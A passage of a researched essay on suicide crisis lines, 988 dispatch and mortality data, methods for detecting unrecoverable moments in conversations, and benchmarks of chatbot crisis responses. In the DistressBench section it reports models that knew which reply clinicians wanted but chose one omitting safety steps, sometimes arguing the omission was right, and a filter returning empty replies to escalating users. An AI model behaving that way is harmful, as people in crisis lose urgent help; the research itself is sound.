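Still, an imperfect detector is well suited to ranking a queue because its mistakes do fairly little harm. A false alarm makes someone else wait a little longer, while a texter the model misses keeps their place in line and still reaches a person. Chatbots have no such queue because they reply to all their users at once, but the people who review flagged conversations at companies such as OpenAI do have one.

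### What happened on 491 urgent calls

The Lifeline introduced common rules partly because counsellors had been doing too little. Brian Mishara and colleagues monitored calls to US crisis centres in 2003 and 2004 and, in results published in 2007, identified 33 calls during which a suicide attempt was in progress. Counsellors were known to have sent emergency services in six, and eight callers changed their minds. In the other 19 (57.6%), Madelyn Gould and colleagues report, the researchers observed nothing that reduced the danger. In a separate 2007 study, Gould's team found that centres had started an emergency rescue for 37.9% of callers who had acted just before calling.

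The Lifeline approved its first policy on imminent risk in January 2008 and required centres to follow it from the end of January 2012. From February to September 2012, 132 counsellors at eight centres filled in a form after every call from someone they considered at imminent risk. They reported 491 such calls, of which 99 involved an attempt in progress.

| What the counsellor reported | All 491 calls | 99 calls with an attempt in progress |
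|---|---|---|
| Emergency services sent with the caller's agreement | 19.1% | 30.3% |
| Emergency services sent without it | 24.6% | 47.5% |
| Risk fell enough that emergency services were not needed | 39.1% | 10.1% |
| None of these | 17.5% | 13.1% |

The columns add up to slightly more than 100% because centres sent help both with and without agreement on a few calls.

On 192 calls, the risk fell enough during the conversation that nobody had to send emergency services. All but four of these calls ended with the caller agreeing to at least one specific step. For the whole group of 491, the most common steps were a safety plan or similar action by the caller (43.6%), a follow-up call from the centre (28.9%) and the involvement of another person (25.5%).

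Talking was much less likely to be enough once an attempt was in progress. Centres sent emergency services on 76.8% of those calls, about twice the 37.9% in the earlier study. The new policy may well have contributed to the increase, but four of the eight centres had been chosen for their experience in following up suicidal callers, and the counsellors knew about the study and were reporting on their own work.

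Counsellors were also less likely to act without the caller's agreement when the two connected well. They did so on 18.2% of calls with high engagement, compared with 53.7% of calls with low engagement. This supports the Lifeline's emphasis on rapport, although some callers may have been too unwell or too determined to engage with anyone. Even in the group with the least engagement and apparently the highest risk, 62.3% of callers agreed to at least one step, which could include an ambulance.

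A weak connection also left counsellors knowing less about the caller. In that same group, they often didn't know whether the caller felt trapped, had reasons for living or was intoxicated. In nearly 40% of all 491 calls, counsellors did not know whether the caller had attempted suicide before, although Lifeline guidance told them to ask. Gould and colleagues suggest that counsellors may stop assessing and start intervening once they have heard enough to worry them.

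The counsellor's own experience may matter too. Volunteers acted without the caller's agreement on 42.7% of their calls, compared with 23.7% for paid staff. But volunteers also answered calls for only 6.6 hours a week on average, compared with 28.5 for paid staff, so the researchers could not separate the effects of employment and practice. They also could not tell which group made better decisions, because inexperienced counsellors may send the police too soon and experienced ones may have become too comfortable with danger.

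The study couldn't settle this because it didn't follow callers after the call ended. The researchers saw no ethical or practical way to ask people in such danger for consent to be contacted later, so nobody knows how many of the 192 callers were still safe the next day.

### Same policy, different thresholds

Centres have also differed in how often they send emergency services. In 2007, four centres gave the Lifeline data on 42,242 calls, and they had sent the police or an ambulance in response to 2.4% of them. The rate was 0.5% at one centre (44 of 9,707 calls) and almost 19 times as high at another, at 8.5% (280 of 3,283).

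Some of this variation may be justified, since one centre may receive more calls from people in immediate danger and another may have a mobile crisis team to send instead. But the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline concluded that centres also differed in how they defined imminent risk or responded to it, and argued that callers in Maine and California should be able to expect similar treatment.

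The overall dispatch rate has remained at about 2%. Drapeau combined reports from centres for the financial years 2020 to 2023 and counted 38,759 dispatches in 1,968,317 calls. Centres classed about 3.4% of the calls as imminent risk. The much higher dispatch rates in Gould and colleagues' study are compatible with the overall rate, since that study covered only urgent calls.

The 2% includes people who agreed to the help or asked for it. Centres reported 16,779 voluntary and 16,402 involuntary dispatches. In the remaining 5,578 cases, about one dispatch in seven, responders could not find the person, and the records do not show whether they had agreed. Involuntary dispatches therefore made up 0.8% to 1.1% of all calls.

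These figures are rough because centres reported voluntarily, used different methods and sometimes submitted conflicting entries for the same month. It is also unclear whether centres counted a call as imminent risk if the danger had passed by the end. Whether a call is counted can therefore depend on the counsellor's threshold at the time and on how the centre records calls afterwards.

### Should anyone send help without consent?

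Many people fear this step even though it is uncommon. Drapeau reports that in an April 2023 poll of 5,052 US adults by the Pew Charitable Trusts and Ipsos, 41% were concerned that law enforcement would come if they used 988, 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital, and 23% that they might end up in jail.

*The Problem with 988* (Leigh, Latty and colleagues, 2024), a report from the peer-support line Trans Lifeline, calls for an end to involuntary interventions. It draws on 210 survey responses and interviews with 26 people who had been through mental health crises. Participants whose calls had led to an emergency response described police violence, forced medication, assault, lost jobs and stronger suicidal thoughts afterwards. The report argues that the danger is greatest for people who already face discrimination, including Black, LGBTQ+ and disabled people.

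A survey of this kind can show that serious harm happens, but not how often. To find out, the authors sent freedom of information requests in July 2022 and June 2023 to the federal agency that funds 988. In July 2024 they received a partial reply with nothing about emergency interventions. They also asked hotlines for data, but most did not provide any.

They also dispute the 2% figure, citing a 2022 study in which states reported that an average of 3.6% of crisis calls led to a police dispatch, with a maximum of 17.3%. But that study included centres outside the 988 network, and the median state reported 2.0%, so it is better evidence that rates vary than that the 2% figure is wrong. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that 988 had received 15.8 million calls by early 2026. Even at a steady 2%, about 316,000 of those calls would have led to a dispatch.

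The report's argument about trust applies to many more callers. Some participants held back information so that the counsellor would not send anyone, which makes the safety questions less effective. Others avoided hotlines. One participant had lived with suicidal thoughts for a long time and called to keep them from becoming dangerous, but found that less experienced counsellors reacted to the word "suicide" itself. Another described the safety questions as a gate to get through before receiving any help.

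Leigh and colleagues want counsellors to explain at the start of every conversation that an intervention is possible. They also want to abolish risk assessments, arguing that these assessments predict suicide poorly. Research on prediction supports this argument when counsellors infer danger from someone's history. It is less relevant when a person says they have just attempted suicide, because the counsellor then has little left to predict.

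The 988 Lifeline accepts much of the criticism. It acknowledges in *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* (2024) that contact with emergency services can be traumatic and dangerous, and that the value of a police response in preventing suicide is questionable. It now requires centres to look for alternatives to 911 and to teach counsellors about police violence, discrimination, the shame an involuntary intervention can cause, and the hospital bills that may follow. Some critics think too little has changed. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that the December 2022 policy had dropped the term "active rescue" but worked in much the same way.

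The Lifeline defends involuntary intervention by arguing that a refusal during a crisis may not reflect what the person wants. It argues that most suicidal people remain ambivalent about dying, and that contacting a suicide prevention service is a sign of this ambivalence. Severe distress can also keep people from seeing other options, and psychosis or intoxication can further impair their judgement.

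The argument from ambivalence is plausible but hard to apply to an individual caller. On the 491 urgent calls, counsellors rated the caller's ambivalence about dying as moderate or high in 33.4% and as low or absent in 44.8%, and did not know in the rest. Some callers may have been more ambivalent than they sounded. But a counsellor who assumes everyone is ambivalent cannot treat any refusal as genuine.

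The case for overriding a refusal is strongest when an attempt is in progress, because the danger is already present, the person may soon be unable to respond, and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. The case is weaker when someone at imminent risk is still talking. Yet of the 121 calls on which centres sent emergency services without agreement, Gould and colleagues' figures imply that only 47 involved a known attempt in progress. In the other 74, the counsellor reported no attempt in progress or did not know whether there was one.

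Nobody has measured whether involuntary interventions prevent more deaths than they cause. A fair count would include people who are alive because an ambulance came, people the response harmed, and people who never called because they were afraid of it. That last group may be turning to other sources of support. Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* reports that Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher at Syracuse University, surveyed adults under 50 and found that far more of them said they might seek support from generative AI than from 988. Her finding does not show that fear of the police is the reason, since many respondents may not have thought of 988.

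### Deaths since 988 began

Several studies have found that people feel better after calling. Gould (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*, describes an early evaluation at eight centres in which callers rated their intent to die and hopelessness significantly lower at the end of the call than at the start. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reviewed nine studies of telephone crisis lines, all of which found less suicidal distress after the calls. Some callers would have felt better anyway, since the worst periods often pass within hours. A calmer caller may also still be in danger later in the week.

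Vishal Patel, Michael Liu and Anupam Jena published a study in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026. They used death records from January 1999 to June 2022 to estimate how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide if earlier trends had continued. They expected 39,901 deaths from the launch of 988 in July 2022 to the end of 2024. Becker's Behavioral Health's *988 lifeline tied to 11% drop in youth suicide deaths* reports that 35,529 occurred, which is 4,372, or 11%, fewer than expected.

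The researchers made several comparisons to check whether 988 might be responsible. Suicide deaths were 18.2% below expectation in the ten states where answered calls had risen most, compared with about 11% below in the ten states with the smallest increases. According to *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (Shastri, 2026), the gap was smaller among people over 65, who are less likely to use the service, and there was no similar change in England, which had no comparable new line. The decline remained when the researchers left the pandemic years out of the model.

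Together, these comparisons make it reasonable to think that 988 prevented some deaths, but they don't show that it prevented all 4,372. The expected number of deaths is a projection, and something else that changed after mid-2022 could have lowered the actual number. Deaths were also well below the projection in the states where calls increased least, which suggests that either 988 helped there too or something else lowered deaths nationwide. Ueda-Ballmer points out that the states with the largest increases in calls may also have invested more in other kinds of suicide prevention.

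The study also cannot show which part of the service helped, because it has only a single count of deaths for each state. The launch brought a shorter number, more publicity, a text service, better answer rates in chat and about $1.5 billion in funding. More people also received safety plans and follow-up calls, and police visited some people without their consent. Richard McKeon, a former federal official who helped establish 988, told the Pew Charitable Trusts for *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes* (2026) that the text service and faster chat were probably crucial.

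Pew also describes a government survey of 437 adults who had used the Lifeline. About 98% said contacting it had helped, and 88% said the call had stopped them from engaging in suicidal behaviour. Two thirds had made a plan for future crises with the counsellor, and they were more likely than the others to say the call had helped and had kept them from acting. The plan may have helped, or people who were already calmer and more willing to talk may have been more likely to make one. The survey also could not include anyone who had died. Most centres cannot answer these questions from their own records because they lack good data on what happens to people after the conversation ends.

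## Can points of no return be defined and detected in a conversation?

Without records of what happened afterwards, nobody can identify the point in a crisis line's old conversations when it became too late to help. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of actions and their results, have defined such a point exactly. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) applies this definition to intensive care, where doctors make a series of treatment decisions and hospitals record who survived.

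### Dead ends and remaining hope

In this field, a state is the whole situation at one moment. In a conversation, that includes everything the person has written and everything relevant they have kept to themselves.

A dead-end state is one from which a bad outcome is certain, whatever anyone does next. A rescue state is one from which a good outcome is certain if someone chooses the right action at every step, so a wrong decision can take a patient out of it. Most real situations are neither, because a good outcome is possible but nobody can guarantee it.

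To find dead ends, Fatemi and colleagues estimate two values for each action in each state. The first, Q_D, counts −1 if the bad outcome eventually happens and 0 if it doesn't. The second, Q_R, counts 1 for the good outcome and 0 otherwise. Both assume that the best available actions follow. Q_D therefore gives the smallest chance of a bad outcome that remains after an action, with a minus sign in front. Adding 1 gives the greatest hope that remains:

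Greatest remaining hope = 1 + Q_D

In a dead end, Q_D is −1 for every action and no hope remains. Under the paper's safety rule, the probability of choosing an action must never exceed the hope that remains after it. For example, if a treatment has at least an 80% chance of leading to death or a dead end, a system that follows the rule will choose it at most 20% of the time.

In the seventh message of the invented conversation, Dana writes that it will be tonight and that she is logging off. Suppose a chatbot is choosing between two replies to this message. The bad outcome is serious harm to Dana, and all the probabilities are made up.

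| | Asks her to stay and talk | Wishes her good night |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the reply leads straight to a dead end | 10% | 60% |
| Chance that she avoids the dead end but comes to harm later, despite the best replies | 10% | 10% |
| Smallest remaining chance of harm (−Q_D) | 20% | 70% |
| Greatest remaining hope (1 + Q_D) | 80% | 30% |

The rule would let the chatbot wish her good night up to 30% of the time, which is far too often when a much better reply is available. The rule limits how often the system takes dangerous actions but doesn't pick the best action, which suits a hospital whose data are too limited to show which treatment is best. It also fails in a dead end, where the limit is zero for every action but the system still has to do something. In a conversation, the remaining hope would be more useful for ranking possible replies than for limiting how often the chatbot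 gives each one.

### Dead ends in intensive care

Fatemi and colleagues tested the method on the records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, of whom 1,881 died. For every four hours of care, the records held 44 measurements and one of 25 combinations of fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. They trained neural networks to estimate the two values, then tested the networks on patients whose records were not used in training.

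A day before death, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments that non-survivors received, compared with 0.6% of those that survivors received. Two days before death, it classed 2.7% of non-survivors as already in a dead end, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. Most non-survivors did not start in a dead end, since 89.3% of them had no flag in their first eight hours. The method rarely raised false alarms, but it missed most deaths, with only about a fifth of non-survivors having the most serious flag four hours before death.

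These flags are also much looser than the definition. A true dead end has a Q_D of −1, but the system raised its most serious flag at −0.25 if Q_R was also low enough. The researchers chose these thresholds to reduce errors, and they warn that a flag does not prove a dead end. They also counted cases as deaths when a patient asked to stop treatment or staff disconnected life support, so some apparent dead ends may partly reflect a decision to stop treatment. They insist that nobody should use the flags to deny a patient treatment, and a chatbot should never take a flag as a reason to stop trying to help.

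Outside a hospital, where such danger is rare, most flags would be false despite the low false positive rate. If one person in 1,000 were in such danger, the rates measured a day before death would make about 98% of flags false.

A later version, described in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023), estimates the whole range of results that might follow a treatment. It judges the treatment by the worst part of that range, because an average can hide a small chance of disaster. It indicated risk 10 hours earlier on average than the previous version and increased detection by 20%. Designers can adjust how cautious the system is by choosing how much of the range counts as the worst part.

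Fatemi and colleagues suggest that their method could also be used for automated dialogue if negative outcomes can be clearly identified. That condition is difficult to meet when the user may be suicidal, because the chatbot usually doesn't learn what happened. The chatbot also chooses among an almost unlimited number of replies, far more than the 25 actions in their study.

### The states next to a dead end

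A person who is still writing is rarely in a strict dead end. They may still agree to wait, call a friend or say where they are, even after an attempt has begun.

Whether a state is a dead end also depends on who is trying to help. If someone has harmed themselves and stopped replying, a chatbot that can only write messages may have nothing left to try, but a crisis line that knows their address can still send an ambulance. Giving a chatbot a reliable way to involve another person could therefore remove some dead ends that better wording could not.

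Fatemi and colleagues illustrate the definition with a game in which a player moves around a grid, looking for an exit. Once the player enters a certain region, they will eventually die whatever they choose, though it can take many moves. Nothing on the grid shows where the region begins. The researchers point out that the squares next to this region may matter most, because they may be the player's last chance to avoid it.

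Dana's seventh message is like one of those squares. If she closes the chat and nobody else knows, the chatbot can do nothing more. A detector needs to recognise the moment before that, when some replies would lead her to close the chat and others might not. If it recognised only the dead end, it would raise the alarm too late for the chatbot to act.

### Scoring pivotal moments

The pivotal-moment measure in *Hanging in the Balance* comes close to this. Nguyen and colleagues took the idea from an economic theory of suspense. A chess position is suspenseful if the likely next moves would lead to very different chances of winning, and they treat the likely next replies in a conversation like those moves. They score each moment in three steps:

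1. A language model trained on 10,000 Crisis Text Line conversations writes ten replies that a counsellor might plausibly send next.
2. A second model, the forecaster, reads the conversation with each reply added and estimates the probability that the texter will leave abruptly before the end.
3. The score is the variance of the ten estimates, which is their average squared distance from their mean.

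Suppose a moment has three possible replies instead of ten, and the forecast probabilities that the texter will leave are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5, and the variance is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09) ÷ 3 = 0.06. At a second moment, the forecasts are 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, so the mean is 0.80 and the variance is (0.0004 + 0 + 0.0004) ÷ 3, or about 0.0003. The variance is more than 200 times as high at the first moment, but the second is worse on average because the texter will probably leave whatever the counsellor writes.

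Measuring how much the replies themselves vary would be simpler but less useful. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a person could answer a question about their name in countless ways, and the answer would rarely affect how the conversation ends.

The researchers applied the measure to 1,000 conversations. The texter had left abruptly in half of them and had rated the counsellor as helpful in the other half. Counsellors took an average of 102.0 seconds to reply at the most pivotal tenth of moments and 94.5 seconds at the least pivotal tenth, although their replies were about equally long. This suggests that counsellors also found the most pivotal moments harder. The simpler measure of variety showed no clear difference.

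After the most pivotal moments, the forecast changed more in response to what the counsellor wrote, and it was about as likely to worsen as to improve. This is weaker evidence than the response times because it comes from the same forecaster. The forecaster was 73% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, so part of any variance may be its own error.

One of the researchers also compared the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring moments in each of 20 conversations and picked the highest-scoring moment as more pivotal in 16 of them. Random guesses would do that well less than 1% of the time, but the test used only one judge and the most extreme pairs.

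Ten simulated replies are also too few to reveal rare mistakes. If a chatbot gives a disastrous reply once in 1,000 tries, that reply will appear in a sample of ten only about 1% of the time.

### When the outcome is leaving

The measure's main limitation is that it forecasts only whether the texter will leave. A texter who puts down the phone because a friend has arrived would probably count as a failure, while one who rates the counsellor as helpful and dies the next day counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they use these terms narrowly and that outcomes closer to the person's well-being would be better, if they were available.

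This choice may help explain why the message about a week of planning scored low. The replies counsellors were likely to send may have had similar effects on whether the texter left, but they could still have differed in whether anyone asked about the plan or made it harder to carry out.

The same failure could occur at Dana's seventh message. She has said she is leaving, so a forecaster would probably predict a high chance of her leaving whichever reply she received, and the variance across replies would be close to zero. A forecast of whether she survives the night might differ enormously between replies.

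The average of the forecasts is still useful, even if their variance isn't. A poor reply is hard to correct when the person is very likely to leave, so in the two worked cases the low-pivotal moment is harder to recover from, as long as something serious is at stake. A detector could combine a high chance of leaving with what the person has said about danger and timing.

A follow-up study, *Adapting from Downturns* (2026), partly improved the measure of outcome. Nguyen, Olson and colleagues used a language model to rate how well each conversation had ended, from 1 to 5, with high scores for texters who felt supported and calmer. Its ratings agreed with human judgement 94% of the time. In conversations that ended badly, the researchers looked for the "downturn", the counsellor's reply after which the forecast chance of the texter leaving rose most.

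Just before a downturn, texters were more likely than at random moments to ask for help, describe overwhelming distress or, in the extreme, say they wanted to die. So a statement about suicide can come at a moment when the reply matters a lot, even though the message about planning did not score that way. Outside downturns, some texters said they had to go or were going to sleep, which the researchers regard as poor opportunities to change the conversation. That makes sense if the goal is to keep someone talking, but a chatbot should be especially alert when Dana says good night.

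The study focuses on leaving because a crisis conversation usually happens once, with no later session to put things right, and a texter who leaves early may still be at high risk. According to the study, though, some people disappear because their phone battery has died. Even with the new rating, the outcome measure doesn't cover what happens after the conversation.

### Waiting to see whether things improve

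The second step of the pivotal-moment method is a form of conversational forecasting. After every message, a model estimates the probability that some event will happen later in the conversation, and it raises an alarm if the estimate passes a threshold. Most work in this field predicts when online arguments will turn into personal attacks. Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, compared 13 models on arguments from Reddit, half of which ended in an attack. The best model was right 71% of the time.

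They also tested whether a model that had raised an alarm could correctly withdraw it. In every 100 conversations, the most accurate model rightly withdrew about eight alarms and wrongly withdrew about seven. An argument that seems to have cooled can therefore still end badly, and the same may be true of a conversation with a user who seems calmer. In Crisis Text Line conversations about grief, *Empath* (2026) found five emotional patterns that were about equally common, including early relief, late recovery from high distress, and high distress that never eased. High distress halfway through is therefore poor evidence of how the conversation will end.

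Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, ask almost directly whether a tense moment is recoverable. When their forecaster is about to raise an alarm, a language model writes ten possible next messages. If more than seven of them bring the forecast back below the threshold, the system waits for the real message before deciding.

Waiting reduced the share of peaceful conversations that set off an alarm from 34.3% to 26.7%, but it also reduced the share of attacks the system caught in time from 76.1% to 68.4%. Overall accuracy stayed at 70.9%. In 1,000 conversations, half of which end in an attack, that would mean about 38 fewer false alarms and 38 more missed attacks. A Reddit moderator might welcome this change, because too many false alarms make such a tool useless. But when someone has said they intend to die, a missed case is worse than a false alarm,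 at least if the alarm only leads to a question.

Kim and colleagues suggest that a system could instead raise the alarm early if its simulated replies show a conversation rapidly getting worse. That would suit crises better. But their method simulates only one message ahead, because simulating several quickly takes much more computation.

Longer simulations would also need realistic behaviour from the person in distress. In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ten sets of counselling conversations, some real, some partly reconstructed and some written by language models. The artificial ones often reached a believable ending, but the simulated patients responded less realistically to what the counsellor had just said. Some improved because the conversation had reached the stage where patients were supposed to improve. A detector trained on such conversations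 could learn when people tend to recover without learning which replies help them.

### Finding the turning point afterwards

Another approach is to ask a person or a language model where a finished conversation went wrong. Coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks step by step, provide a good test of this approach because researchers can restart them from any step. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted one agent from many points in each of 47 failed runs, about 331 times per run, to estimate its chance of success at each point. They placed the point of no return at the first step from which they could be confident that this chance stayed below 15%.

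They then asked four advanced language models to read the same runs and mark the first mistake. Of the 162 steps the models marked, only seven matched the step where the chance of success fell most. In 66% of cases, the chance did not fall at all at the marked step. The two newest models also found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. Success typically became much less likely when the agent adopted a wrong idea, often while it was only reading files, and the visible error came later. Similarly, someone who reads a transcript and blames the chatbot's final message may miss the earlier reply that led the user to stop confiding in it.

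In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chances declined over several steps without one decisive failure. Even with hundreds of restarts, the method was poor at identifying the single worst step, but it was more reliable at showing that a run had passed the point of no return. If conversations decline in the same way, a detector should estimate how much room for repair is left, and searching for one fatal message may be misguided.

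In the coding study, Shen and colleagues measure the chance that the same agent will succeed if it continues in its usual way. A dead end is a stricter condition, in which even the best possible actions would fail. A conversation could therefore be unrecoverable for one chatbot but recoverable for a better one, or for a human counsellor. The agent's own chance of success may be the more useful measure in practice, because it indicates when to hand the conversation to someone else.

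*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) offers a third definition, the latest stage of a task at which giving an agent a missing piece of information still clearly improves the result. In its experiments, that stage came 30% of the way through when the information concerned the goal and was critical to the outcome. The equivalent in a conversation would be the latest point at which correcting a poor reply still improves the outcome. This is close to what recoverability means, but it can't be measured with a suicidal person because the same conversation can't be replayed with the correction made at different points.

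### What a detector of recoverability would need

Severity, pivotality and recoverability require different measurements, and only the first two have one.

| | Severity | Pivotality | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How serious is the danger? | How much could the next reply change the outcome? | Could someone still correct a poor reply in time? |
| Measure | Columbia scale or a crisis line's safety assessment | Variance of forecasts after simulated replies | None established for crisis conversations |
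| Outcome data | None needed to grade what the person says | So far, whether the texter leaves | What happened afterwards, and when help arrived |
| Dana intends to die tonight and is logging off | High | Probably low for leaving, perhaps high for survival | Low |
| A texter with no suicidal thoughts asks what to do next | Low | Often high | High |
| Main weakness | Doesn't show how long the person will stay | Can be low when every likely reply leads to a similar forecast | The time left is usually unknown |

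To fill the last column, researchers would first need to know what happened after the conversation. Some crisis lines have shown this is possible. The Beijing hotline in *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* reached 1,656 of 2,000 young callers at least once over the following year, and 278 of them (16.8%) had attempted suicide or committed another suicidal act. But the 344 callers it could not reach were more likely to have reported high intent at the start of the call. A detector trained only on the callers who were reached would therefore lack outcome data for people who may have been in the most danger.

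Research on crisis lines also rarely measures later outcomes. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, identified only one randomised trial that measured effects beyond the call. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* found that studies of telephone lines measured outcomes in such different ways that their results are hard to combine.

Recoverability depends on time, so records of these conversations would need to show when the person acted, when anyone noticed that a reply had been poor, and when better help reached them, as well as whether the person came to harm. They would also need to include mistakes that someone corrected. If researchers studied only conversations that ended in death, they couldn't distinguish errors that were beyond repair from those nobody had tried to repair.

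The hardest requirement to meet is a comparison between different replies at similar moments. Nobody could ethically assign suicidal users to a reply that is likely to be harmful. Researchers could instead compare two replies that experts consider equally reasonable, or use differences that already exist. Crisis Text Line assigns texters to counsellors at random, so if some counsellors habitually ask about timing and others don't, a difference in what later happens to their texters would be some evidence about the effect of asking. The counsellors might also differ in other ways, but they would not have chosen the easier cases.

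Even then, serious harm within hours is rare enough to make such comparisons difficult. If it followed one in 1,000 conversations of a certain kind, and a better reply halved that rate, a trial would need about 47,000 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the outcome were as common as the 16.8% in Beijing, about 240 people in each group would be enough to detect a halving. But the 16.8% covers a whole year, in which a single reply is only one of many influences.

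A more practical intermediate outcome might be whether the person answered the next question, contacted someone they trust, or was safe the next morning. These outcomes are closer to recoverability than just whether the person left the conversation, and they happen often enough to study. A chatbot company could ask users who had mentioned suicidal thoughts whether they would agree to a check-in the next day. The company would learn little about deaths this way, and the people in most danger might be the least likely to respond, but it would begin to learn which poor chatbot replies someone had managed to correct.

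## Do chatbots recognise a crisis when a user is in one?

A chatbot that doesn't notice a crisis is unlikely to correct a poor reply in time. To respond well, a chatbot has to at least notice the distress, judge how urgent it is, and offer help that fits. It can do one of these well and another badly. Dana's chatbot noticed her distress and offered some help, but it couldn't judge the urgency because it never asked whether she meant to act.

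*TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on three similar tasks. The models had to name the type of crisis in a message, grade the severity of suicide risk on the Columbia scale, and write a reply, which another model rated from harmful to fully appropriate. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, was the most accurate at naming the type of crisis, while the newer GPT-5.1 did best on severity and on the replies. Models adapted for mental health did worse than general-purpose ones and tended to underestimate severity. Most models often classed violent thoughts as no crisis.

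### Recognition without the next step

In October 2026, the AI company Scale AI published *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a larger test of newer models. It uses 718 conversations in which licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. The subjects include suicide planning, psychosis, grief and loneliness. The user sends one message in 299 conversations and three in nearly all the others.

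For each conversation, a clinician also listed criteria for a good final reply, typically nine or ten, and weighted them by importance. A language model had drafted most of these lists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added many of their own. The researchers ran 25 models three times on every conversation, and a panel of three language models judged which criteria each final reply met. On a sample of 75 conversations, the panel agreed with individual clinicians more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another.

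| What the criteria covered | Met by the median model | Met by the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Suitable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Steps to reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Saying that it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models were much better at avoiding harm than at doing something useful. The last row matters least because the drafting model included a criterion of this kind in every list, whether or not it was relevant to the conversation. Most models were good at recognising a crisis, but Llama 4 Maverick, an older model from Meta, met only 20.2% of the recognition criteria.

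In the study's best-known result, 12,824 (35.3%) of the 36,337 replies that met every criterion for recognising the crisis missed at least one resource or safety step that the clinician had asked for. In TIME's article on the study, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), the summary said that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources". A reader could easily misread this as saying that a third of users in a recognised crisis got no referral.

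The true figure is much lower. Rein and colleagues checked a random sample of 200 conversations with a missing step for any encouragement to contact a crisis line, emergency services, a professional or a trusted person. They found some in 94.5% of the conversations, and in 77% the chatbot named a crisis line or emergency service. In 18%, the final reply contained no such encouragement. If the sample is representative, about 6% of all recognised crises ended with a reply that didn't encourage the user to seek human help, and in about 2% no reply did.

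Most of the 35.3% is therefore incomplete or generic advice. That can still be serious, since a suggestion to see a therapist is little help to someone who intends to die tonight. In 8% of the sample, the model offered nothing adequate for the risk the user had expressed.

The timing of a referral also matters. In 25 of the 120 longer conversations in the sample, an earlier reply pointed the user to human help but the final one did not. A user whose situation hasn't changed can scroll up to find the number. But Dana's situation changes between her fifth and seventh messages, and a number near the bottom of an earlier list is a poor substitute for an urgent referral in the final reply, which may be the last one she reads.

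Models rarely left out a step because they couldn't identify what the clinicians wanted. The researchers showed 22 of the models their own replies that had failed a criterion, each next to a reply that met it, and asked which was the better message to send and which met the criterion. Weighted by importance, 85% of the failures involved a model that could identify the satisfactory reply but did not prefer it, and only about 4% involved a model that couldn't tell the two apart. When the missing item was a resource, 39.4% of the models' explanations included an argument that leaving it out was right. Some of these arguments may be correct, since the experiment could not establish which reply would have been better for the user.

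### Does urgency change the reply?

Rein and colleagues conclude that models do not improve as a disclosure becomes more urgent, although a chatbot should be most careful when a user is closest to acting. On DistressBench, the average score was 70.5% when users were thinking about harm, 70.0% when they were planning it and 71.9% when they were acting on it.

Each conversation had its own list of criteria, so a model could write very different replies to a lonely user and to one with a plan, and still meet 70% of the criteria both times. But the models left out about the same share of what clinicians wanted when there was least time to add it later as they did in less urgent conversations.

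The model that helped to analyse the 200 conversations also had difficulty judging urgency. One of the researchers separately read 20 of them, and in six cases rated the risk as imminent when the model did not. The model may therefore have under-triaged those six, meaning it treated urgent cases as less urgent than they were. The 20 conversations were not typical, because the researchers had deliberately included extra ones without a referral.

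Chatbots respond to some signs of danger. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, put 30 questions about suicide to five chatbots, 100 times each. Clinicians had sorted the questions into five levels of risk. In the public apps, the chatbots directly answered 48.4% of the high-risk questions but only 4.6% of the very high-risk ones. But recognising a dangerous question is different from recognising an urgent moment. Dana's seventh message asks for nothing, so a chatbot that has only learned to avoid certain answers would have nothing to refuse.

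Safety filters can also react to the wrong sign. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of DistressBench runs, including 34.2% of those in which the user's agitation was escalating but only 0.8% of those about suicide planning. The researchers traced the empty replies to a filter but couldn't tell whether it was Anthropic's or part of the service they used to access the model, and people using Anthropic's own app may never encounter it. The newer Fable 5.1 returned an empty reply in 1.7% of runs. A test that counts every refusal as safe would have scored these empty replies as safe.

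### Companion apps at two stages of a crisis

People also confide in companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer a simulated friend, partner or other character. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared such apps with four general-purpose chatbots at two stages of a crisis. In the first, which the researchers call ideation, the simulated user has thoughts of suicide but no specific plan. In the second, the user is planning it.

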